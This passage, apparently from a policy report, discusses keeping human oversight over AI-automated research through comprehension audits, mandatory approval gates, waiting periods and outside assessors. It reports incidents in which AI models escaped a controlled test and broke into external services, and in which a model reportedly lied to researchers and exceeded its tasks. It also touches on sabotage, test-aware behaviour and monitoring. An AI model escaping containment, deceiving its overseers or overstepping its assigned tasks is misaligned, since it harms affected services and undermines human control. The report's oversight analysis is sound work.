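| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it | Which leaked test questions would the new filter miss? |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | How did you arrive at the 74%, and did anything about it look odd? |
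| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Nobody has to explain why the model reasons better than the last one |

Under the last row, contributors need to understand how large models work only as well as the rest of the field does. This addresses the objection that no one fully understands them.

The process has six stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Onboarding | Auditors with the qualifications of subject experts learn the company's systems, methods and standards |
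| Monitoring | They follow code changes, experiments and coming releases, and look for signs of falling attention, such as less time spent inspecting agents' output |
| Selection | They choose contributions within a fixed budget, some at random and some because of warning signs |
| Audit | They study the work, question the contributors and write a graded report |
| Response | The company fixes the problems or appeals |
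| Strategic updates | Auditors and a review board look for trends, compare the auditors' standards and revise the grading rules |

In the fourth stage, the auditors prepare without telling the contributors. They read the code, the results and the records of decisions, looking for evidence of what people understood at the time. They may use AI to navigate this material, but they must understand the work themselves. Then they announce the audit and hold the meeting soon enough that the contributors don't have time to fill gaps in their understanding.

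The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. Contributors can use tools, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If they learned something only after finishing the contribution, they have to say so. Auditors follow up on vague or rehearsed answers and make allowances for nerves, disability and working in a second language.

The engineer who approved the loosened filter after 50 seconds would probably do badly in an audit. She could repeat the agent's summary, but she couldn't explain what happens to a test question with one word changed. If the auditors chose that dataset, they could find the problem before anyone noticed a strange score.

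The three grades are pass, conditional pass, and failure. A pass requires adequate answers on every aspect, though minor gaps are acceptable. A conditional pass covers weaknesses in a less critical area, or knowledge the team lost when someone left. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining staff about two months to learn what a departed colleague knew. One critical gap is enough for a failure.

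After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on it until the team shows that it has closed the gap. The pause stays in place during an appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and has to roll back what it has already released.

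The grade measures understanding, not the quality of the research. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure still passes because its members understand the system, including the part they put off. A team doesn't fail for a mistaken scientific judgment either. It could therefore pass with a bad idea it understood very well, so somebody else still has to decide whether the work should go ahead.

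### The proposed pilot

Nobody has run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal in October 2026 and acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. They want a leading company to host a pilot in which grades would not stop any work.

Two outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning the company's systems, then do about two audits a week, completing 22 in about three months. Auditing 22 contributions would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail, by the sampling calculation in the previous section. The auditors would need about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, mostly for 22 ninety-minute meetings with four people each. The staff figure excludes training the auditors and setting up their access.

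The pilot would test whether the procedure is practical. In at least 90% of cases, auditors should finish preparing within the time allowed, and meetings should take place on schedule. The auditors would also grade separately, with a target of 90% agreement on each topic. This agreement target would be easy to meet if nearly everyone does well, because two auditors who each marked a random 5% of topics as deficient would agree about 90% of the time.

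It would be harder to find out whether the audits measure understanding. Bodkin and colleagues admit that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't. The pilot could distinguish between these by including a few teams known to have a poor understanding of the work. For example, volunteers could spend a day with an AI summary of a colleague's project and then take the audit as if the project were their own. If they passed, the audit would need more work before anyone relied on it to stop a release.

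At 22 audits in 1,000 hours, each audit takes about 45 hours of auditor time and seven hours of staff time. At the 17 audits a quarter that Bodkin and colleagues use as an example, a company that audited ten units separately would need about 15 full-time auditors. Seven hours of staff time is modest for a contribution that may have taken weeks. Finding the auditors may be harder, since they need the same expertise the companies are competing to hire. The largest burden would probably fall outside the audits, because people would have to spend more time reading and questioning their agents' work to pass.

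### Nuclear licensing and recorded explanations

Other fields already test whether people understand their work. In the United States, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may operate a nuclear reactor's controls. The 2024 version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, requires candidates for a licence to pass a written examination and an operating test. Once licensed, they take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep a licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter.

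Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. An AI company might similarly ask anyone who approves training runs to plan and analyse a small experiment by hand each quarter.

Nuclear licensing tests operators before they take responsibility, whereas a comprehension audit tests a team on work it has finished. A company could use both. But a reactor operator learns one plant, built on physics that engineers understand well. An AI researcher's methods change every few months, so a licence based on last year's methods might be little evidence that the researcher understands current ones. Testing people on particular contributions avoids this problem.

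A recorded explanation would be a lighter test of the same kind. For example, research conference organizers who worried that authors were submitting AI-written papers they didn't understand could ask for a video of an author explaining each paper.

A video would take far less work than an audit, so the conference wouldn't need to limit the check to a sample. But the author would choose what to talk about, could record it as often as she liked, and could read out an explanation that an AI system wrote. Nobody would be there to ask her questions, such as what happens if one assumption fails.

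An AI company could ask for a short recorded explanation with every major contribution and fully audit a few of those contributions. Auditors could also compare the team's recorded explanations with its later answers.

### Cramming and shallow questions

Most people would study if they heard an audit was coming. To limit this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, an agenda the contributors haven't seen, and follow-up questions. They also want to protect staff from punishment so they have less reason to cheat. This approach should work fairly well for a large contribution, because even a quick learner can't absorb months of decisions in a day or two. It would work less well for a single data filter, which someone could learn in an evening.

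Forgetting may be a bigger difficulty, because the audit is supposed to measure what people understood when they approved the work. An engineer who understood it in July and has since moved on to three other projects may sound in October like someone who never understood it. Auditors may therefore have to choose recent work or give people credit for notes they wrote at the time, which would help to distinguish the two cases.

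Auditors who lack expertise, time or access could also ask questions that are too easy. Bodkin and colleagues would give them long engagements, full access and a review board that checks their work. But even an expert may mistake a fluent explanation for understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users fell furthest behind when they had to find and explain errors, so a conversation about design could miss the ability that suffers most. It would be sensible to add Lin and colleagues' planted bugs to the audit meeting. An auditor could show the team two versions of the team's own filter, one of them broken, and ask which they would approve.

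### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and a person who becomes a "moral crumple zone" protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame. An engineer who has to approve 2,000 agent-written changes a day could easily become one, and she might be blamed even more if an audit exposed how little she understood.

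Bodkin and colleagues reply that the audit judges a team, that a failure can't affect anyone's performance review, and that an executive has to make sure the problems are fixed. These are good rules, but a company can't fully enforce them. If a release is delayed by two weeks, everyone will know whose answer caused it. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that people should be responsible for what they control. If a company sets a workload that makes understanding impossible, its managers should answer for the result. An audit report would then record the grade along with how much work the team had to approve and how much time it had.

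### Will people still need to understand?

One objection is that the audits protect a skill that will soon be obsolete. Few programmers can read the machine code their programs turn into, and they don't worry about it because compilers are extremely reliable. If automated reviewers become better than people at finding faults, people might likewise no longer need to understand what they approve. Some researchers already aim for this. Bodkin and colleagues mention a published agenda for fully automating AI research and the startup Recursive, which wants AI systems to improve themselves. Both acknowledge that doing so safely is an unsolved problem.

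Bodkin and colleagues argue that people should keep control until a developer has made a strong, evidence-based case that AI review is adequate. They cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. Lin and colleagues make a version of Bainbridge's argument that more reliable automation leaves people less prepared for the failures that remain.

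Lin's argument isn't enough to settle the matter. If failures became rare and mild enough, losing the skill to handle them would be acceptable, as it was with machine code. But people came to trust compilers because they translate according to published rules and decades of use have exposed their faults. An automated reviewer of AI research has to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and there are no such rules for that. Selsam also fears that models may soon bias their advice on alignment, and that they will behave well whenever they recognise a test. If he is right, favourable reports from one model about another would be poor evidence that either is safe.

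People may still be able to give up much detailed knowledge. The engineer with the data filter doesn't need to be able to write the search for leaked questions, as long as she knows that an exact match misses reworded copies and asks for a report that would reveal them. An automated reviewer could take over that judgment too, but the company would first need people who understand leaked questions well enough to test whether the reviewer catches them.

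## Which decisions need a mandatory gate, and what makes it hold?

Understanding a piece of work well enough to approve it can take days, so a company has to choose which decisions deserve that much attention. For those, it can set up a mandatory gate, a human checkpoint where work stops by default until a named person approves it on evidence specified in advance. A team can spend several days on each gate if it has five a month, but with 500 it will soon be approving them with little or no review.

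### When a gate is worth the delay

The case for a gate depends on how hard a step is to undo, how much later work depends on it, how new it is, and whether a fixed test can settle the matter. A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Let p be the chance that the work has a serious fault, c the chance that the approver catches it, and L the extra loss if the company discovers the fault later instead of now. If the delay costs D, the gate is worth having when

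p × c × L > D

L is large when a step is hard to undo or when much later work depends on it. New kinds of work have a higher p, because nobody has yet learned how they go wrong. A good fixed test lowers p, since it removes many faults before a person reviews the work.

For a routine bug fix, p might be 2%, c 60% and L three hours of repairs. The gate would then save about two minutes on average, which is less time than it takes to read the change.

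Suppose a training run costs $100 million over 100 days and has a 5% chance of a fault that would force the team to start over halfway through. An approver who catches half of such faults saves $1.25 million on average. A two-day review that leaves the chips idle costs $2 million, so the gate loses money. If other experiments can use the chips during the review and recover 85% of that cost, the delay costs only $300,000 and the gate saves a net $950,000 on average.

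The inequality doesn't help much when the possible loss is a model breaking into other companies' systems, because nobody can put a believable figure on L. In such cases the harm can't be undone, and that is reason enough to require a gate.

| Decision | How hard to undo | What depends on it | How new | Can a fixed test settle it? | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code fix | Easy | Usually little | Familiar | Mostly | No |
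| New data source | Easy before training, very hard afterwards | Every model trained on it | Often new | Partly | Yes, once per source |
| Large training run | The team can stop it but can't recover the computing | The next model and its successors | New in scale or method | Partly, through rehearsals | Yes, at the start and before each increase in scale |
| First internal use of a stronger model | Access is easy to withdraw, but not the effects of what the model did | Most later research | New by definition | No | Yes, the strictest |
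| Public release | Possible if the company hosts the model, impossible once others download the weights | Customers and the public | New | Partly | Yes |

A one-line fix to the script that launches training runs could remove a gate, so the size of a code change is a poor guide to whether it is routine. A company should list the files that control its monitoring, safety tests and approvals, and require a person to approve any change to them.

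The decision to train on a data source needs a mandatory gate because nobody has a dependable way to remove the source's influence from a trained model without retraining it. A search can determine whether the source contains test questions, but a person has to decide whether the company should train on, say, ten million transcripts of its own agents at work.

Internal use probably deserves a stricter gate than release, although companies have usually made their most formal decisions at release. A stronger model begins to write code, filter data and analyse experiments on the day staff get access. If the company discovers six weeks later that the model has been sabotaging or bungling some of that work, it can switch the model off quickly but then has to find everything it touched. A release gate may also come too late or never. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers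 from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them.

### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

A drug manufacturer in the European Union can't sell a batch of tablets until a Qualified Person has certified in a register that the factory made and checked it as the law and the product's marketing authorisation require. Under the EU's medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, every manufacturer must have at least one such person permanently at its disposal. The person needs a university-level qualification in a field such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine, and normally at least two years' practical experience with a licensed manufacturer.

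The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lets her rely on colleagues' records, audits and a quality system that she has good reason to trust, rather than test each tablet or watch each machine herself, but she remains responsible. An AI company's approver would have to work similarly, since nobody can read everything behind a large training run.

The arrangement works largely because someone else decided in advance what evidence is required. For example, the marketing authorisation specifies how much active ingredient a tablet may contain, and the factory can't widen that range after a bad result. An AI company needs to set the number of attempts in advance as well as the pass mark, because test scores vary from run to run. If a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck, a team that runs the test five times and reports the best result has a 67% chance of reporting a pass.

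A batch also stays in quarantine until the Qualified Person signs, even if she is ill or undecided. The launch script for a training run could likewise require a signature that matches the hashes of the dataset, code and settings. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a related rule that OpenAI adopted for runs already under way. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert and have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This still depends on somebody acting, so the rule would be stronger if the software paused the run automatically and left people to restart it.

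The approver needs enough time to review the evidence, and a release date fixed months ahead tends to cut that time short. A company can prevent this by giving the approver a set period, such as three working days, after the last test result arrives. A late result then delays the launch instead of shortening the review.

The approver also shouldn't be responsible for the schedule. EU rules require a drug manufacturer to have separate heads of production and quality control. The Qualified Person works for the manufacturer and may well feel pressure to sign, but the authorities can suspend her if she neglects her duties, so signing improperly may be worse for her than delaying a batch. An AI company's approver has no such licence, but the company could at least have her report to the board instead of the head of research, avoid tying her pay to launch dates, and require anyone who overrules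 her to do so in writing.

The Qualified Person only has to establish that a batch is a faithful copy of a medicine regulators have already judged. Her job translates well to checking that a dataset or a training run matches an agreed plan. It translates less well to the first internal use of a stronger model, because a new model has no approved original to match. Somebody has to write the specification first, and some of it will be guesswork.

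### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks are the closest they have to such a specification. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

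For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The second test is measurable, but it gives its result late. If a generation takes four weeks at that pace, three generations will have passed after three months, each developed with help from the one before.

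OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, recommends what to do when a model reaches a threshold. The company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic still has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's own research, and it said this autumn that the threshold had been reached, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's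 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company went on developing models, although it has since added restrictions. Its policy has long left the main decisions to the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer, while changes to the policy need the board's approval.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the person with the most say over whether work may continue past a threshold also answers to investors for the launch date. A drug company's chief executive can dismiss or replace a Qualified Person, but can't lawfully sell a batch without a certificate from one. The two AI companies' boards could come closer to that safeguard by requiring their own approval, with published reasons, before anyone waives a threshold.

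### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, says the company did not name the other four. OpenAI responded with the 20 July shutdown and the two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

The restart was more like a gate than the pause, which came only after the harm. OpenAI reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume, and some of it needed changes first. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while researchers trained smaller models to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI didn't say who would end the hold or what result would be good enough, so an outsider can't tell whether the hold would count as a mandatory gate.

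The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's earlier checks, which did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as Sol, a model in the same series as Astra. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

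The stricter limits on Astra from 7 August reduced OpenAI's total computing only slightly. Computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but increased computing for other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI did not publish the totals, but the percentages imply their relative sizes. If a 17.2% rise in the other models' computing offset 85% of the loss, those models must have been using about 2.9 times as much as Astra beforehand. Astra therefore had about a quarter of the total, which fell by just over 2%.

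As a check on one dangerous model, the restriction wasted little computing, much like the gate on the $100 million training run when other experiments could use the chips. But rebuilding a research environment takes engineers away from research, and OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays". A pause can also free computing for the work needed to end it. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for Astra experiments went into testing the safety and security improvements.

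Anthropic didn't pause as OpenAI had. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might call for a pause. That claim is hard to reconcile with the article's observation that every major AI company had recently reported a cyber incident.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, only about four weeks after it tightened the restrictions. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for hacking. The Critical threshold therefore sets conditions for going ahead, and its value depends on how demanding those conditions are and who decides whether the company has met them.

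### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which would have made those faults more dangerous.

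This is the best public example of a gate that held. People judged the test results inadequate and refused approval within weeks of the planned launch, when the previous model had only just gone on sale. They refused because of alignment, where standards are vaguer than for hacking and it would have been easy to argue that results just short of the standard were good enough.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the refusal seems to have delayed an improved Astra by a month or two. Whether OpenAI kept the same standard depends on how it tested the new version. If GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, with the same pass marks, the gate worked both times. But if engineers adjusted the model until it passed those tests, the result would be weaker evidence than a first-time pass, and OpenAI would have needed new tests to check whether the fault was gone. A decision against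 release also leaves open whether staff and agents may keep using the model. If GPT-6.1 had continued to write research code inside the company, the fault could have affected its successor even if no customer ever encountered it.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule for this gap. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines a law for the leading companies. Parekh (2026) sets out its terms in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. Companies would also have to assess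 the risks whenever they start to train such a model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and so could thresholds for models whose safety lagged behind their abilities.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use the model for research that would make future models more capable, although safety and security work can go ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the period could grow. The company has also delayed pre-training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. It is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse.

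A waiting period gives people time to look, but it isn't a gate, because the work starts when the time is up unless someone objects. To turn the 14 days into a gate, Anthropic would have to say which tests the model must pass in that time and who has to sign, and extend the wait if they haven't signed. The company has come closer to this with the postponed pre-training, which it says it will delay further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

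The wait also slows research by much less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait after each new AI model postponed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the new one makes research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old one would have taken 50 days with the new, so each wait sets research back ten days. On these figures, the wait alone won't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could add.

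Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Six 14-day waits would delay that level by at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

Those are objections to using the wait to slow research. Even if a 60-day wait barely did that, it could be valuable as time for testing. Some faults appear only when a model has worked for a long time, remembered earlier sessions or cooperated with many copies of itself. If such a test takes ten days, a 14-day wait leaves too little time to fix a fault and test again. Nobody noticed the first of Anthropic's break-ins for about three months, so even a 90-day wait wouldn't guarantee that faults are found.

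annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a version that would be harder to evade. A developer would file the hash of a model's saved weights with an auditor, and could use those weights only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period might start at ten days and rise to 90. Training could continue meanwhile, because a ban on that would encourage developers to set aside fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named set of weights for one purpose, such as stopping another model that was already causing damage. The hash matters because it prevents a developer from testing one version and using another.

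In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project discussed a far longer lag, under which companies could use only AI systems at least nine months old for AI research. Anthropic's researchers in August 2026 would have had to work with models from November 2025 or earlier. Claude led 26% of the company's measured work that month, up from less than 1% in February, even though researchers had newer models than those in February. A nine-month lag would therefore undo most of the recent automation, nearly all of which would remain under a 60-day wait.

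In December, Lifland (2026) replied to Amodei's plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calling it a step in the right direction but asking for much more. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If so, no test result available after 60 days could justify going ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly doubts Amodei's assumption that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

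David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the other side as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, Axios reported in December. The charge is weakened by the fact that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would burden Anthropic and not small startups. But they could still favor Anthropic over a rival. If "significantly more capable" means more capable than the company's own last model, a rival that catches up with a single new model would have to wait 60 days to use it, even if it is no better than the one Anthropic's researchers already have. A law could avoid this by comparing each model with the best one that any company has already cleared.

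### Doubts about red lines

Both the frameworks and Amodei's thresholds depend on someone setting a limit. A "red line" is a limit that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 were split over whether a red line was a good idea for AI that automates research, and even those in favour saw difficulties.

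One difficulty is defining the threshold. "Autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to measure, while a precise threshold, such as a score on a named test, measures something other than the danger. A forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Another participant noted that even software that speeds up programs could count as self-improvement. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might need unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a line drawn too early could block harmless progress and one drawn too late would be useless. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

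The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and did the interviews before agents led a quarter of the work at Anthropic. One sceptic expected that AI might reach a threshold and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Anthropic reached its own threshold this autumn without an obvious catastrophe, which gives that view some support. But the models had been doing much of the research for months by then, which is the problem with waiting for proof.

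Gates avoid part of the definition problem because they can depend on events instead of capabilities. The company's own records show when a training run starts and when staff first use a new model, so a check can be required at those points without anyone first showing that the model is dangerous. The remaining difficulty is judging the evidence, which is easier to manage. An approver can refuse because three moderate results together look bad, or because a test turned out to measure the wrong thing, which a fixed threshold doesn't allow. But an approver's judgment can also be swayed, so a good gate combines it with a fixed minimum that nobody inside the company can waive. The minimum would rule out the worst cases, and a person would decide the rest.

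A company might avoid a gate triggered by a model's "first use" by describing a much stronger model as a further stage of the old one. Annawang's proposal therefore covers any set of saved weights that is substantially more capable than the last set to complete its waiting period. This again requires measuring capability, though the question is narrower.

### Delay, competition and what the gates caught

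Of these stops, only the shelving of GPT-6.1 is known to have kept a specific model from customers because of specific failures. The July pause followed a break-in that better containment should have prevented. Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week delay, so the delay is a precaution and has caught nothing so far. That leaves only one clear success, though there have been very few opportunities for one.

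Counting refusals won't reveal much for the same reason. If a tenth of all requests deserve a refusal and a gate has handled 20, there is about a one in eight chance that even a perfect approver would have refused none of them. Planted faults, such as a training plan whose dataset contains test questions, would reveal more here too.

A delay hurts a company more when its rivals keep working. Constantin quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months and spends six weeks at a gate that its competitors don't have, it loses half its lead, and a team that expects this will press for a quick approval. Most delays can be shorter. A company can test saved weights throughout training so that most of the evidence exists before the run ends, and the last stage of approval then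 takes days.

Kahn reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defences against AI attacks. This is a better argument for exempting defensive work from a wait, as Anthropic has done, than for having no wait. But Pachocki also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants the companies' frameworks to become mandatory.

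Shared rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, since a company that waits 60 days loses no ground to rivals that also wait. But each company would have to believe that the others were waiting, and outsiders can't see when a company first uses a model internally. A rival that secretly used a new model from day one would gain two months of better research, and its competitors would see only that its next model arrived early.

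## Who outside the company can check that the gates are real?

Outsiders can't tell a company whose gates work from one whose gates exist only on paper. OpenAI's statement that people make its main decisions is probably true, but an outsider can't check whether any work would have stopped if those people had refused to approve it.

Suppose a company says a named person approves every training run above a certain size, and shows an auditor 40 signed approvals. All 40 may be genuine, but the computing cluster's records list 46 runs above that size. If the auditor samples only from the approvals, she will never find the six runs that lack one. If she instead picks ten runs at random from the cluster's records and asks for the approval behind each, she has a 79% chance of finding at least one without it. She also needs some evidence that the cluster's records are complete, such as bills from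 the firm that rents out the chips.

She could then check provenance records to see what each approver saw and for how long. She could also watch an engineer try to start a harmless run without a signature, to find out whether a refusal would have had any effect. This test takes a few minutes and is harder to fake than a policy document.

She would also want to see past refusals, which companies rarely publish. According to testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, said its requests for more data had delayed models at other times. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes this testimony, notes that few details are known about when and why the committee used its powers.

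### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most extensive outside study of automated research so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, or roughly half a person-year in total. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also gave it forecasts for a future model.

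METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. It relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR estimated that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The answer depends quite heavily on the method of analysis. Other approaches gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

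METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Adding unpublished data on recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

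METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private assessment. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

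The closeness mattered because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already met it, and Anthropic has since said so too.

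However, METR was measuring speed, not whether people's approvals were meaningful. If every approval at Anthropic had become a formality last spring, the test scores, headcount and computing figures would look much the same. Interviews might have revealed it, but fifteen interviews are few for a company running tens of thousands of agents at once.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and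 couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing a faster way to train models could help rivals who take less care. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can trust METR to report a fact, but they need to see ambiguous evidence to assess METR's judgment of it. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

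Outside investigators have been able to publish more about a narrower subject, the behaviour of particular AI agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They looked mainly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

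An audit of gates might also need fewer redactions than a study of research speed. A company could disclose who approved a training run, when, and how many requests that person refused, without revealing how it trains its models. The evidence the approver relied on is more sensitive, so an auditor might have to describe its quality without publishing it.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Anthropic has pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September 2026 by promising to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the first four organisations. Two of them have set out their own terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing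 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
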